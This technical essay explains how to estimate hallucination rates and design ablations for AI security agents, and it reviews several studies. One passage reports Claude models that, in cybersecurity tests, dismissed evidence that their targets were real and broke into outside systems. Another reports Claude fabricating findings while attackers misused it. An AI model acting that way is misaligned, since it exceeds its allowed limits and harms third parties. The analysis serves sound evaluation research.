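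Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts. It escalates 1,000, and analysts check them all and find 50 hallucinated decisions. It closes the other 9,000. Reviewers check a random sample of 90 of these and find 3 hallucinated decisions.

| | Decisions | Checked | Hallucinated among those checked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 |
| Closed | 9,000 | 90 | 3 (3.3%) | 300 |
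| All | 10,000 | 1,090 | 53 | 350 |

Pooling the checked decisions gives 53/1,090, or 4.9%. This is wrong because escalations make up 92% of the checked decisions but only 10% of all decisions. The correct estimate weights each group by its real size, as with the judge's flagged and unflagged actions:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 3.5%

Each of the three hallucinated closures therefore represents 100 in the estimate. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate among closures is 0.7% to 9.4%. Multiplying by 0.9 and adding the 0.5 points from escalations gives an overall rate between about 1% and 9%. Checking the 1,000 escalations took more than ten times as much work as checking the 90 closures but barely narrowed this range.

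Pooling happens to overstate the rate here, but if the reviewers had found 9 hallucinated closures instead of 3, the pooled rate would have risen only to 5.4%, while the weighted rate would have been 9.5%. A vendor that pools its checks can therefore report a fairly steady rate even as hallucinated closures become much more common.

Checking more closures would narrow the range. If 900 were checked and 30 of them were hallucinated, the overall rate would lie between about 2.5% and 4.8%. A team that only wanted to measure the rate could save effort by checking fewer escalations. Checking 190 escalations and 900 closures would keep the total at 1,090 checks and give nearly the same range.

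The 90 closures must be a random sample, or at least one in which the team knows each alert's chance of selection. Alerts that somebody reopened after a complaint or a breach don't meet this requirement. They are much more likely than average to contain a mistake, so giving each a weight of 100 would inflate the rate. The team can instead add each one to the total as a single known error, outside the sample.

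Random checking works for hallucinated decisions because they are fairly common, including among harmless alerts, but it doesn't work for missed attacks, and weighting can't fix this. If one closure in 10,000 hides an attack, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 closures for a 95% chance of finding even one. A SOC can estimate how often the agent misses attacks by staging attacks on its own network and counting how many the agent closes, though the estimate then covers only attacks its own staff thought of.

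### How many organisations measure any of this

Few organisations seem to be in a position to do these calculations. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Splunk of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. 62% of respondents said they frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems failed, and 56% said they can't measure the quality of the agents' output. The respondents mostly diagnose outages, so the figures are only a rough guide to security teams. Splunk also sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in finding that monitoring is inadequate.

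In the same survey, 58% said they can reliably catch it when a model invents an answer. If both percentages cover all respondents, they add up to 114%, so at least 14% said both that they can't measure output quality and that they reliably catch hallucinations. Neither percentage is a hallucination rate. People who catch some inventions may not realise how many they miss, and they can't find out without checking a random sample. Unclear responsibility is part of the problem, since 38% said their organisation hasn't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent.

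### Cases without a denominator

Most of what is publicly known about hallucination in real security work comes from individual cases. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of attackers who used its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Examples included claims to have obtained login details that didn't work, and publicly available information presented as an important discovery.

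The two examples would get different labels. The attackers could test a claimed login in seconds. The public information was real, but Claude was wrong about its importance. A check for invented names or passwords would miss that error, and two labellers might disagree about it.

"Frequently" and "occasionally" can't be turned into rates without knowing how many findings Claude reported, so it could have fabricated one in ten or one in a thousand. The case does show that an agent can fabricate results in a real operation, on live networks, with tools that return genuine output. These errors mattered because the attackers had to validate Claude's results before using them. The case can't show whether a newer model would do better.

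Maintainers of open-source software receive security reports with invented findings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of the security reports the project had received that year were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. At about two reports a week, that amounts to roughly 11 junk reports and 3 genuine ones out of 54 by early July.

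Stenberg's figures use all the reports curl received as the denominator, whether or not they were written with AI. Calculating the hallucination rate of AI bug-finding would require the number written with AI, which is unknown. The 11 junk reports could be all of the AI-written reports or a third of 33, since good ones may have passed unnoticed because nothing about them looked artificial. The number of findings that users discarded before submitting is also unknown. The 20% does measure the burden on the maintainers, who have to investigate a false report before they can reject it. The figures are from mid-2025, and both the models and the people submitting reports have changed since.

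Cases like these are still useful. One confirmed example refutes a claim that a system never invents results, and a collection can supply categories for a labelling guide or situations for a test such as MIRAGE-Bench. Comparing two products by their numbers of known incidents is much riskier, because the product with more incidents may have more users, better logs or a more honest owner.

### When the instructions and the observations conflict

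Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes incidents that are harder to label. During four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

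Under Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness definition, the break-ins count as hallucinated actions, because the models carried on despite observations that the target looked real. But a strict labeller could also mark stopping for that reason as hallucinated, because it would have contradicted the model's instructions. The definition needs a rule for which input takes priority when two conflict.

A reasonable rule is that instructions can set goals and limits but can't settle facts. Being told that a company is simulated is good evidence at the start of a test, but it should count for less with each sign that the company is real. Under this rule, the claim "this target is simulated" begins as supported but false, like the false log entry about APP-3, and stops being supported once the observations clearly outweigh the instruction. A labeller has to mark the step where this happens. Labellers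 may well choose different steps, so it would be sensible to publish the rate for both an early and a late choice.

The label also depends on what the model wrote after that step:

- If it never mentioned the signs, it overlooked part of its input, which Zhang and colleagues would count as hallucination.
- If it explained them away with an invented reason, such as a statement in the instructions that isn't there, the explanation is a hallucinated claim.
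- If it recognised that the target might be real and attacked anyway, it may have made no false statement at all. The fault is in what it was willing to do.

Anthropic classed the behaviour as misaligned, which fits the last of these best, but "discounted" could describe any of them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice. Classing all four incidents as "hallucination" would suggest that better evidence could have prevented them, but more evidence might not have changed the behaviour of a model that already suspected the target was real. Pausing to ask whether the target was real would have been faithful to both the instructions and the observations.

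## How to design an ablation of a planning or memory module

A hallucination rate doesn't show which part of an agent causes the errors. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or disable one part of the system and measure what changes. But removing a planning or memory module usually changes several other things about a run, and any of them could explain the result.

### What an ablation estimates

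Let v(S) be an agent's average result when it has the set of modules S. An ablation of module i estimates

v(S with i) − v(S without i)

so the answer applies only to that particular S. Suppose a planner and a reviewer each catch every order to isolate a machine that doesn't exist. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still catches the orders. A team that removed them one at a time could conclude that both were useless and drop both, and only then would the invented orders get through.

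Adding modules one at a time to a bare agent can also be misleading. A memory module may have no effect on an agent that makes a single search, but a large effect once a planner makes the agent run twenty searches.

Both designs need k + 1 conditions for k modules. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, needs 2^k, or 4 for two modules and 32 for five. It also measures interactions, meaning how much one module's effect depends on another. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a compromise for four modules that runs 8 of the 16 combinations. The researchers chose the eight to keep each module's own effect separate from the joint effects of pairs. The design still mixes up the joint effects of different pairs with each other, so it is better for finding out which modules matter than for explaining how they work together.

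A team that only wants to know whether it can drop a module from its current agent can skip all of this and test the complete agent with that module removed.

### APT-Agent's four conditions

Li and colleagues tested APT-Agent with all four combinations of two modules switched on or off. The rectifier repairs invented tool names. The memory module records each command and whether it worked, then adds this record to later prompts. A run succeeded if the agent broke into a service and retrieved a particular file. They ran each combination 70 times, ten times on each of seven services.

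| | With memory | Without memory | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rectifier | 59 (84.3%) | 46 (65.7%) | +18.6 points |
| Without rectifier | 50 (71.4%) | 38 (54.3%) | +17.1 points |
| Effect of rectifier | +12.9 points | +11.4 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of memory, 18.6 − 17.1, or about 1.4 points, which is one run in 70. On these figures, the effects of the two modules are additive.

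Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total gain among the modules by averaging each module's effect over every order in which the modules could be added. With two modules, each one's value is the average of its two effects in the table. Memory gets 17.9 points and the rectifier gets 12.1, which add up to the full 30-point gain.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Compare the complete agent with the one that lacks the rectifier, 59 successes against 50. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

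√(0.843 × 0.157/70 + 0.714 × 0.286/70) = 6.9 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 26 points. So this comparison alone doesn't establish that the rectifier helps. If the true difference were 13 points, an experiment of this size would detect it slightly less than half the time. An 80% chance would take about 160 runs per condition.

Part of the conclusion still holds because the design is factorial. The estimate of the rectifier's average effect uses all 280 runs, and its interval is about 2 to 23 points. The interval for memory's average effect is about 7 to 28 points. But the interaction could be anywhere from −20 to 23 points, so the modules might well overlap or reinforce each other. The data also don't show that memory matters more than the rectifier, because that ranking depends on the difference between 50 and 46 successes.

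### Task success and the hallucination rate

APT-Agent's ablation measures task success, so it doesn't show how memory affects the hallucination rate. Memory can improve success while raising that rate. Suppose that without memory an agent fails after 30 commands, of which 2 name invented tools and most of the rest repeat a real tool that has already failed. With memory it stops repeating itself, tries new tools, and succeeds after 8 commands, 2 of which name invented tools. The hallucination rate per action has risen from 7% to 25%.

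Li and colleagues counted invented names during the ablation but published only a total across all conditions. In a separate test of memory designs, with five runs each, 16.7% of commands were duplicates with the memory module, compared with 40.5% when the agent got its full conversation history instead. This is the nearest thing to a hallucination rate for memory. Under the faithfulness definition, however, a repeat arguably counts as hallucinated only if the earlier result was still in the prompt. Removing the module could therefore lower the hallucination rate without improving the agent, by turning hallucinated repeats into ordinary mistakes.

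An ablation can measure a relevant error directly. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks. The researchers decided in advance to count tasks in which the agent made at least three observations whose results were already known. Hiding the memory from the model raised the count from 14 to 48 of 241 tasks. They ran each ablated version once and compared it with a full-system run from a separate batch, so some of the difference could come from changes between batches.

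Task success is also worth recording. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to evaluate and operate coding agents, found that improvements measured in one layer often don't carry through to the final outcome.

### Shapley values for more than two modules

With more modules, the Shapley value of module i among N modules becomes

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

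where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of modules in it. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated this for five modules: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Except for the tools, they were mostly blocks of instructions in the prompt. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to answer 100 questions that require facts from several documents. The score was F1, here the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

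The next table shows how much the effect of the same module depends on the comparison. The first two columns come from runs with a single seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. The last two show averages over ten seeds for the comparisons where Liu reports them.

| Comparison | Planning, one seed | Memory, one seed | Planning, ten seeds | Memory, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
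| Added to the bare model | −0.037 | +0.028 | | |
| Added to an agent with tools only | −0.080 | −0.104 | −0.011 | −0.006 |
| Added last, to complete the agent | −0.003 | −0.044 | | +0.007 |
| Shapley value | −0.029 | −0.016 | | |

Liu reports a statistically significant negative Shapley value for planning, but removing planning from the complete agent would barely have changed the score. About 60% of the negative value comes from combinations without tools. Nobody would deploy those agents, which lacked even the standard command for submitting an answer. Because a Shapley value gives such combinations a large share of the weight, it is a poor way to judge whether a working agent needs its planner.

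The ten-seed columns give a stronger reason for caution. With one seed, adding memory to an agent with tools appeared to cut its score by more than a third, from 0.284 to 0.180. Over ten seeds, the scores were 0.233 without memory and 0.227 with it. The Shapley values use the single-seed scores, so they could also change considerably with more seeds. The effects also shrank with stronger models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the combinations Liu tested scored almost the same.

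An average can also hide the fact that a module helps in some combinations and hurts in others. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it by 0.09 when planning and reflection were also present. Publishing the score of every combination with the Shapley values is safer, because readers can then look up the comparison they need.

The same formula can also measure the effect of replacing a module instead of removing it. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs planning, reasoning, action and reflection on either a small default model or the model under test, in all 16 combinations. Its value for planning is the gain from a better planner, which is only weak evidence of how an agent would perform with no planner. Testing every subset is impractical when a memory consists of many separate rules, so *Dual-Grained Agent Memory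 and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) estimates each rule's value from a sample of subsets.

### What else changes when a module goes

A planner adds model calls and text as well as a plan. Removing the lookahead from Hammar and colleagues' system, for instance, also removes the nine simulated recoveries behind each choice, and the agent might have done just as well using that computing power for something else. To match the computing power, the comparison agent could generate the same number of candidate actions with the same number of calls and pick one by majority vote. If lookahead still does better, the improvement probably comes from predicting consequences.

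The step counts in APT-Agent's ablation may conflict with its step limit. On one service, the agent reportedly needed an average of 52 steps to retrieve the file without memory, compared with 3 with it, but the stated limit was 30 steps per stage. Either the 52-step average covers something else, or the runs without memory had a different limit.

A plan may also help for reasons unrelated to its content. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. One group of runs received a prewritten plan for the task, and the other received a sham plan of shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same length in words and the same label. Over 265 matched pairs, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4. (A 95% interval would just about reach zero.) The design is good,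 but shuffled words are much harder to read than a coherent but useless plan. The real plans were also written by hand, with no record of what the writer knew about the tasks. If the writer had seen the solutions, the plans may have contained some of the answers.

Removing memory shortens the prompt, which can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the memory contained. Replacing the memory with neutral filler of the same length controls for this. Liu tried a version of this control and found that agents with real modules scored six to nine times as high as agents with meaningless padding. But the padded agents scored only 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as agents without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools as well. To test the effect of length, researchers should replace only the module in question with padding and keep the rest of the agent unchanged.

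General product documentation is safer filler for a security agent than notes from another incident. Those notes would contain real-looking machine names that the agent might act on, and an evaluator would then be measuring the harm done by the filler. Since any filler might distract the model, it also makes sense to run some incidents with the memory deleted. If the two versions give similar results, length isn't important.

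A planning or memory module can change how many actions an agent takes, or whether it acts at all. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied defences for agents that attackers try to manipulate through tool descriptions. In the agent that one defence affected most, 69% of the attacks the defence stopped ended with the agent making no tool call. The benchmark scores this as a successful defence, though the agent had also stopped doing its job. A planner that makes a security agent more hesitant would lower the number of hallucinated actions in the same way. Evaluators should publish the numbers of actions, abstentions and resolved incidents with every hallucination rate. They should also count crashed runs separately, because Bounite and Iklassov found that when the model server rejected every request, the benchmark reported that no attack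 had succeeded.

Labellers can often guess the condition from the log, because a written plan shows that the agent had a planner. If they expect planning to help, they may give that agent the benefit of the doubt. Someone should remove the plans and memory notes and shuffle the logs before labelling. But whether a claim was faithful depends on what the agent had in its prompt, and the prompt reveals the condition. One solution is to label in two passes. In the first, the labellers see the actions and all the search results from the episode, and mark anything those results don't support. In the second, they see the actual prompts and record whether the agent still had the relevant result.

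Model judges have a similar problem, even if they have no expectations. Suppose 6% of actions are hallucinated with and without the planner, but the judge catches 80% of them in short logs and 60% in the longer logs that the planner produces. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 4.8% without the planner and 3.6% with it, so the planner would appear to remove a quarter of the hallucinations. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's errors separately in each condition.

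### Repeated runs are not new incidents

Two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and turning off deliberate randomness in the model's output didn't remove the gap. A typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, it would be about 4.7 points, so comparing a single run with the module to a single run without it could easily show a 10-point difference even if the module does nothing.

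Much of this variation may come from a few borderline cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Some of the variation comes from the labels. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on 95 tasks and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the model judge wrote new criteria each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured variation from the judge separately from variation between agent runs by running the judge three times on the same saved runs. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 1.0 points for two models, similar to the 0.7 and 1.2 points from rerunning the agents.

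Arbitrary settings can also change the results. In one comparison, Bounite and Iklassov found that changing the seed, which set the order in which the agent saw its tools, altered up to 17% of the agent's individual verdicts. The overall rate moved by no more than 5 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Sorting the tool list one way or the other moved the rate by up to 19 points. If removing a module also reorders the rest of the prompt, the ablation measures the combined effect of both changes. Drawing a new random order for each incident and using it in both conditions avoids this.

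Running the same incidents many times reduces run-to-run noise, but it doesn't show how the module would perform on other incidents. APT-Agent's 70 runs per condition cover only seven services. Suppose the nine extra successes with the rectifier came from two services, five from one and four from the other. If the seven services are treated as a sample of possible targets, the 95% interval for the effect would be −8 to 33 points. If the same nine successes were spread across all seven services, with one or two each, the interval would be 8 to 17 points.

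The usual remedy is to resample by incident. A program draws as many incidents as the original set has, at random and with repetition, keeping all the runs of each incident together. It then recalculates the difference, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Even this method is unreliable with only seven services.

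Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and repeats. Their formula for one agent's score can be adapted to the difference between two conditions:

variance = τ²/n + 2σ²/(nT)

Here n is the number of incidents, T is the number of runs per incident in each condition, τ² is the variance of the module's true effect between incidents, and σ² is the run-to-run variance. Adding incidents shrinks both terms, while adding runs per incident shrinks only the second. In Mustahsan and colleagues' example for a single agent, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

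### Paired tests and sample size

Both versions of the agent should handle the same incidents. Some incidents are much harder than others, and pairing the results by incident removes that source of noise from the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis wherever practical.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an episode contained a hallucinated action, the standard choice is McNemar's test. It uses only the incidents on which the two versions differ. If b incidents had a hallucinated action only without the module, and c only with it, the test statistic is

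χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of incidents needed depends on d, the share on which the two versions differ, and Δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

If the versions differ on 35% of incidents, detecting a 15-point difference takes about 120 incidents, a 10-point difference about 270, and a 5-point difference about 1,100.

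Few security benchmarks are that large. Hammar and colleagues used 25 incidents in their 2026 tests, enough for an ablation to reliably detect only differences of about 32 points or more. Repeated runs on each incident can partly make up for having too few incidents. If half of the variance in the paired differences comes from run-to-run noise, unlimited repeats would cut the number of incidents needed from 120 to about 60.

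### Full runs and frozen decisions

An evaluator can also ablate a module at a single frozen decision, like those in MIRAGE-Bench, by asking the model for its next action once with the memory notes and once with filler in their place. Each test takes one model call per version instead of a whole run. This is a good way to find out whether the notes affect a particular kind of choice.

Testing frozen decisions misses their effects on later steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one agent that began with the same 93 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning. One run then searched a single file for the code it needed, and the other searched the whole directory. Both choices were reasonable, and a test of that decision might have passed both. But searching the directory led the agent to study the code more closely, and only that run fixed the bug.

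Testing on frozen decisions also leaves out the module's effect on run length. Suppose the agent hallucinates in 4% of frozen decisions with memory and 6% without it. If every run takes 12 actions and errors are independent, 39% of episodes with memory and 52% of those without it would contain a hallucinated action. In full runs, however, the agent without memory might repeat itself and need 20 actions, and 71% of its episodes would then contain a hallucinated action. The frozen test would miss more than half of the module's benefit.

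If the saved decisions all come from runs of the complete agent, they include none of the confused situations that an agent without memory gets into, so it is fairer to take half from each version. Even then, saved decisions can only suggest why a module matters. Supporting a claim about an agent's overall hallucination rate requires full runs.

### An example protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether a memory module reduces hallucinated actions in an agent that also has a planner and responds to replayed incidents. The team expects 40% of episodes without memory to contain at least one hallucinated action, and would keep the module if it cut this to 25%. If each episode has 12 independent actions, the rate per action would fall from about 4.2% to 2.4%.

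1. **Write down the plan.** Before any runs, fix the definition of a hallucinated action (here, unfaithful to what the model received), the main outcome (whether an episode contains one) and the main comparison (the complete agent with and without memory). State the smallest difference of interest, 15 points.
2. **Collect 120 incidents.** Near-copies of one attack count as a single incident. None of them should have served to develop the agent.
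3. **Set up four conditions.** These are the complete agent, memory replaced by filler, the planner replaced by an equal number of calls with a majority vote, and both replaced. All four have the same limits on calls, text and time.
4. **Run the complete agent twice.** The second set of runs shows how often the outcome changes when nothing else does. On 30 incidents, also delete the memory without adding filler. This makes 630 runs in total.
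5. **Mix the order.** Run the conditions in random order over the same days with the same model version, so that a change on the server affects all of them. Repeat a run only if the server failed, and record every repeat.
6. **Label blind.** There will be about 7,600 actions. At a minute each, the first pass takes one person about 126 hours. A second person labels a random sixth of the episodes, and the team publishes the four counts of agreement and disagreement.
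7. **Test the main comparison.** Suppose 30 incidents had a hallucinated action only without memory, and 12 only with it. McNemar's statistic is 17²/42, or 6.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. The difference is 18/120, or 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25.
8. **Analyse the rest.** Resample by incident to get intervals for the planner's effect and the interaction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that handles all the conditions together. If the planner also gets a formal test, correct for having made two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, offers Holm's method, under which the smaller p-value must be below 2.5% and the other below 5%.
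9. **Publish the counts.** For each condition, give the number of episodes, actions, hallucinated actions, abstentions, crashed runs and resolved incidents, and the amount of text used. If the test finds no significant difference, the team can say that memory makes no important difference only if the whole interval lies within 15 points of zero.

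## What ablations of planning, memory and review have found

None of the ablations below follows a protocol this strict. Most of them also measure task success and not hallucination.

### Removing lookahead, training or retrieval

The incident-response agent that Hammar and colleagues built in 2025 uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an LLM much smaller than the leading models of the time. The agent has three removable parts, which are fine-tuning, retrieval and planning. Fine-tuning trains the LLM further for this job on 68,000 examples of incidents paired with suitable responses. Retrieval takes names and vulnerability numbers from the logs and looks them up in an outside threat database. Planning looks ahead by simulating a recovery after each candidate action.

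The team tested the complete agent and versions that each lacked one part on 25 incidents from four datasets, with five random seeds. They measured recovery time as the number of actions, counting an action with unnecessary steps as two.

| Version | Recovery time | "% ineffective actions" | Difference | "% failed recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.46 | 8.40 | 5.06 | 3.00 |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 9.58 | 5.10 | 4.13 |
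| Without planning | 20.87 | 15.91 | 4.96 | 7.75 |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 20.48 | 5.20 | 12.64 |

Removing planning lengthened the average recovery by 7.4 steps. The spread between seeds gives a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 8.5 steps, but that covers only these incidents. The effect was about 3 steps on two of the datasets and 11 to 12 on the other two. Treating the four datasets as a sample of possible sources widens the interval to roughly 0 to 15 steps, so the benefit of planning elsewhere could be much smaller or larger.

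Retrieval saved only 1.2 steps (0.5 to 2.0 by the same seed-based calculation). It matters most for vulnerabilities discovered after the model's training. In the team's example, retrieval lets the model propose a fix for the specific vulnerability, when it could otherwise only suggest isolating the machine.

The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning taught the model to choose actions and to predict their effects, and lookahead depends on those predictions, so removing fine-tuning also weakens planning. In addition, the training examples are based on attacks on the team's own test network, and three of those attacks appear in one of the four test datasets.

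The fine-tuned model was faster than the three larger models, which needed 16.2 to 17.3 steps, only when it used planning. Without planning, it was slower than all three. The team didn't give the larger models lookahead, so they might have gained just as much from it.

### A percentage or a count?

The third column has a percentage sign in its heading, but it looks like a count of wasted steps. Recovery time minus that column is about 5 in every row, and between 4.6 and 5.5 for every version on every dataset. There is no reason for the difference to be so steady if the column is a percentage. If it were, the complete agent would also have needed about 12 useful steps and the agent without planning about 18, although both had the same incidents to resolve.

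A count makes more sense because recovery has six stages and one action can complete two of them, so about five useful actions per incident is plausible. The rest of the recovery time would be waste, including the extra step the scoring adds when an action has unnecessary parts.

If the figures are percentages, 8% of the complete agent's actions were ineffective, compared with 16% without planning. If they are counts, about 62% of its recovery time was wasted, compared with 76% without planning. Planning reduces waste on either reading, but neither gives a hallucination rate, because an action with one unnecessary step can still bring recovery closer.

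The last column is odd too. The complete agent's figure on one dataset is 0.44, but the test set had 25 incidents and five false alarms, so five runs of each would make 150 runs, and a single failure would be 0.67%. Either there were more runs than the description suggests, or this column is also mislabeled. The team reports failed recoveries separately from recovery times. If the times exclude failures, the table understates the benefit of planning, because the agent failed more often without it.

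### Abstention and outside feedback

The 2026 system from Hammar and colleagues uses a fine-tuned version of the same small model and adds abstention. Each time it abstains, it receives text explaining why its preferred action would or wouldn't work. Removing abstention raised the average probability of a hallucinated action from 2% to 6%.

This is direct evidence about hallucination but may not be evidence about abstention. The system collects feedback only when it abstains, so an agent that never abstains gets none unless the team supplied it another way. The improvement could therefore come from the filter, the feedback or both.

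The feedback gives the agent a powerful hint by telling it whether an action works. Hammar and colleagues don't say where the feedback in their experiments came from. If it came from the reference plans used for scoring, the agent received part of the answer. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary.

Two extra conditions would separate the explanations. In one, the agent would abstain as usual but receive only the message "try again". In the other, it would never abstain but would receive the same amount of feedback at random steps.

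The difference between 2% and 6% is also uncertain. The 25 incidents produce about 300 actions per run. If the 300 actions in each version were independent, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference would be about 1 to 7 points, and clustering within incidents would widen it.

In the 2026 results, removing lookahead and feedback together raised the average completion time from 12 to 21 steps. This test doesn't separate their effects, but the 2025 agent, which had lookahead without feedback, needed 13.5 steps, compared with 20.9 without lookahead. Lookahead therefore probably accounts for most of the nine steps saved in 2026. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in other ways, including the 2025 agent's retrieval of threat information.

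### AIDA's division of labour

AIDA is the alert-triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed after their five simpler methods missed so many attacks in ALERT-BENCH. It divides an investigation between three LLM roles and one ordinary program:

- The Strategist chooses searches, up to five per round, and then proposes to close or escalate the alert.
- The Executor, the ordinary program, runs the searches and writes the results to a shared record called the Investigation Ledger. No component can overwrite an entry.
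- The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
- The Judge makes the decision or asks for another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge's instructions require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attacks. AIDA missed 7 of these and escalated 12 harmless alerts, for an F1 of 0.958. Direct-Prompt, the best of the simpler methods, missed 91 attacks. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for Direct-Prompt.

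The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. Without these reversals, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts, and its F1 would have been about 0.90. By contrast, Self-Refine introduced more errors than it corrected when it reviewed its own decisions.

These corrections may not have needed a Judge. The Adversary rates the strength of each challenge from 0 to 1. Its rating was at least 0.8 in all 31 overruled cases and at most 0.2 in the other 1,216. A rule that reversed the Strategist whenever the rating reached 0.8 would have produced the same 1,247 decisions.

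### Taking roles out of AIDA

For the ablations, Tsegai and colleagues used 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Version | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
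| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge lowered F1 by 0.057 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.131). But this version also gives the final decision to the Adversary, whose job is to find fault, and it made 12 mistakes, compared with 9 for the Strategist alone. The ablation therefore shows that a critic shouldn't make the final decision, which is a narrower finding than "a separate Judge helps". Applying the 0.8 rule to the Adversary's ratings would be a fairer test of removing the Judge.

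The other differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The interval for the complete agent's advantage is −0.020 to 0.061 over the version without the Adversary and −0.004 to 0.093 over the Strategist alone.

Which version is best also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Without the Adversary, the agent missed two fewer attacks and escalated three more harmless alerts. Removing the Adversary is therefore better if a missed attack is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and AIDA's instructions describe missed attacks as substantially worse. In a working SOC, however, harmless alerts outnumber attacks so heavily that the Adversary's lower false-alarm rate could save far more work than it did in this test.

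The Strategist alone missed 7% of the attacks, while Direct-Prompt missed 40% on the larger sample, so most of AIDA's improvement seems to come from the Strategist rather than the review. One likely reason is that the Strategist is instructed to try other searches when one finds nothing, and to escalate if the alert itself shows signs of an attacker's tool. That advice is especially useful for scans, which produced almost all the attack alerts in this recording, and the team had calibrated the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. No ablation removes these instructions. None removes the ledger either, so the study doesn't show what AIDA's memory contributes.

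On a second recording, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks with two false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist had searched for a web address that occurred only once, so it found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then agreed to close the alert. Neither can run searches, so they depend on what the Strategist found unless one of them notices a gap.

Extra rounds of review can also introduce errors. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, further rounds corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong. With the larger GPT-OSS 120B, they corrected 7 and introduced no new errors.

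These results all concern correct triage. The Adversary's instructions include checking whether the facts in a proposal appear in the evidence, so its saved challenges could give a first estimate of how often the Strategist makes unsupported claims. Tsegai and colleagues don't report that number.

### PentestGPT v2: tools, then planning, then memory

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied agents that search systems for weaknesses by attacking them with permission. They first examined 200 failed runs by five existing agents. In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool it needed or used one wrongly. The other 58% were planning or memory failures, such as losing a password found earlier or persisting with a hopeless approach.

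Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, addresses both kinds. It has fixed interfaces to 38 security tools, a planner and a memory. The planner gives each line of attack a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

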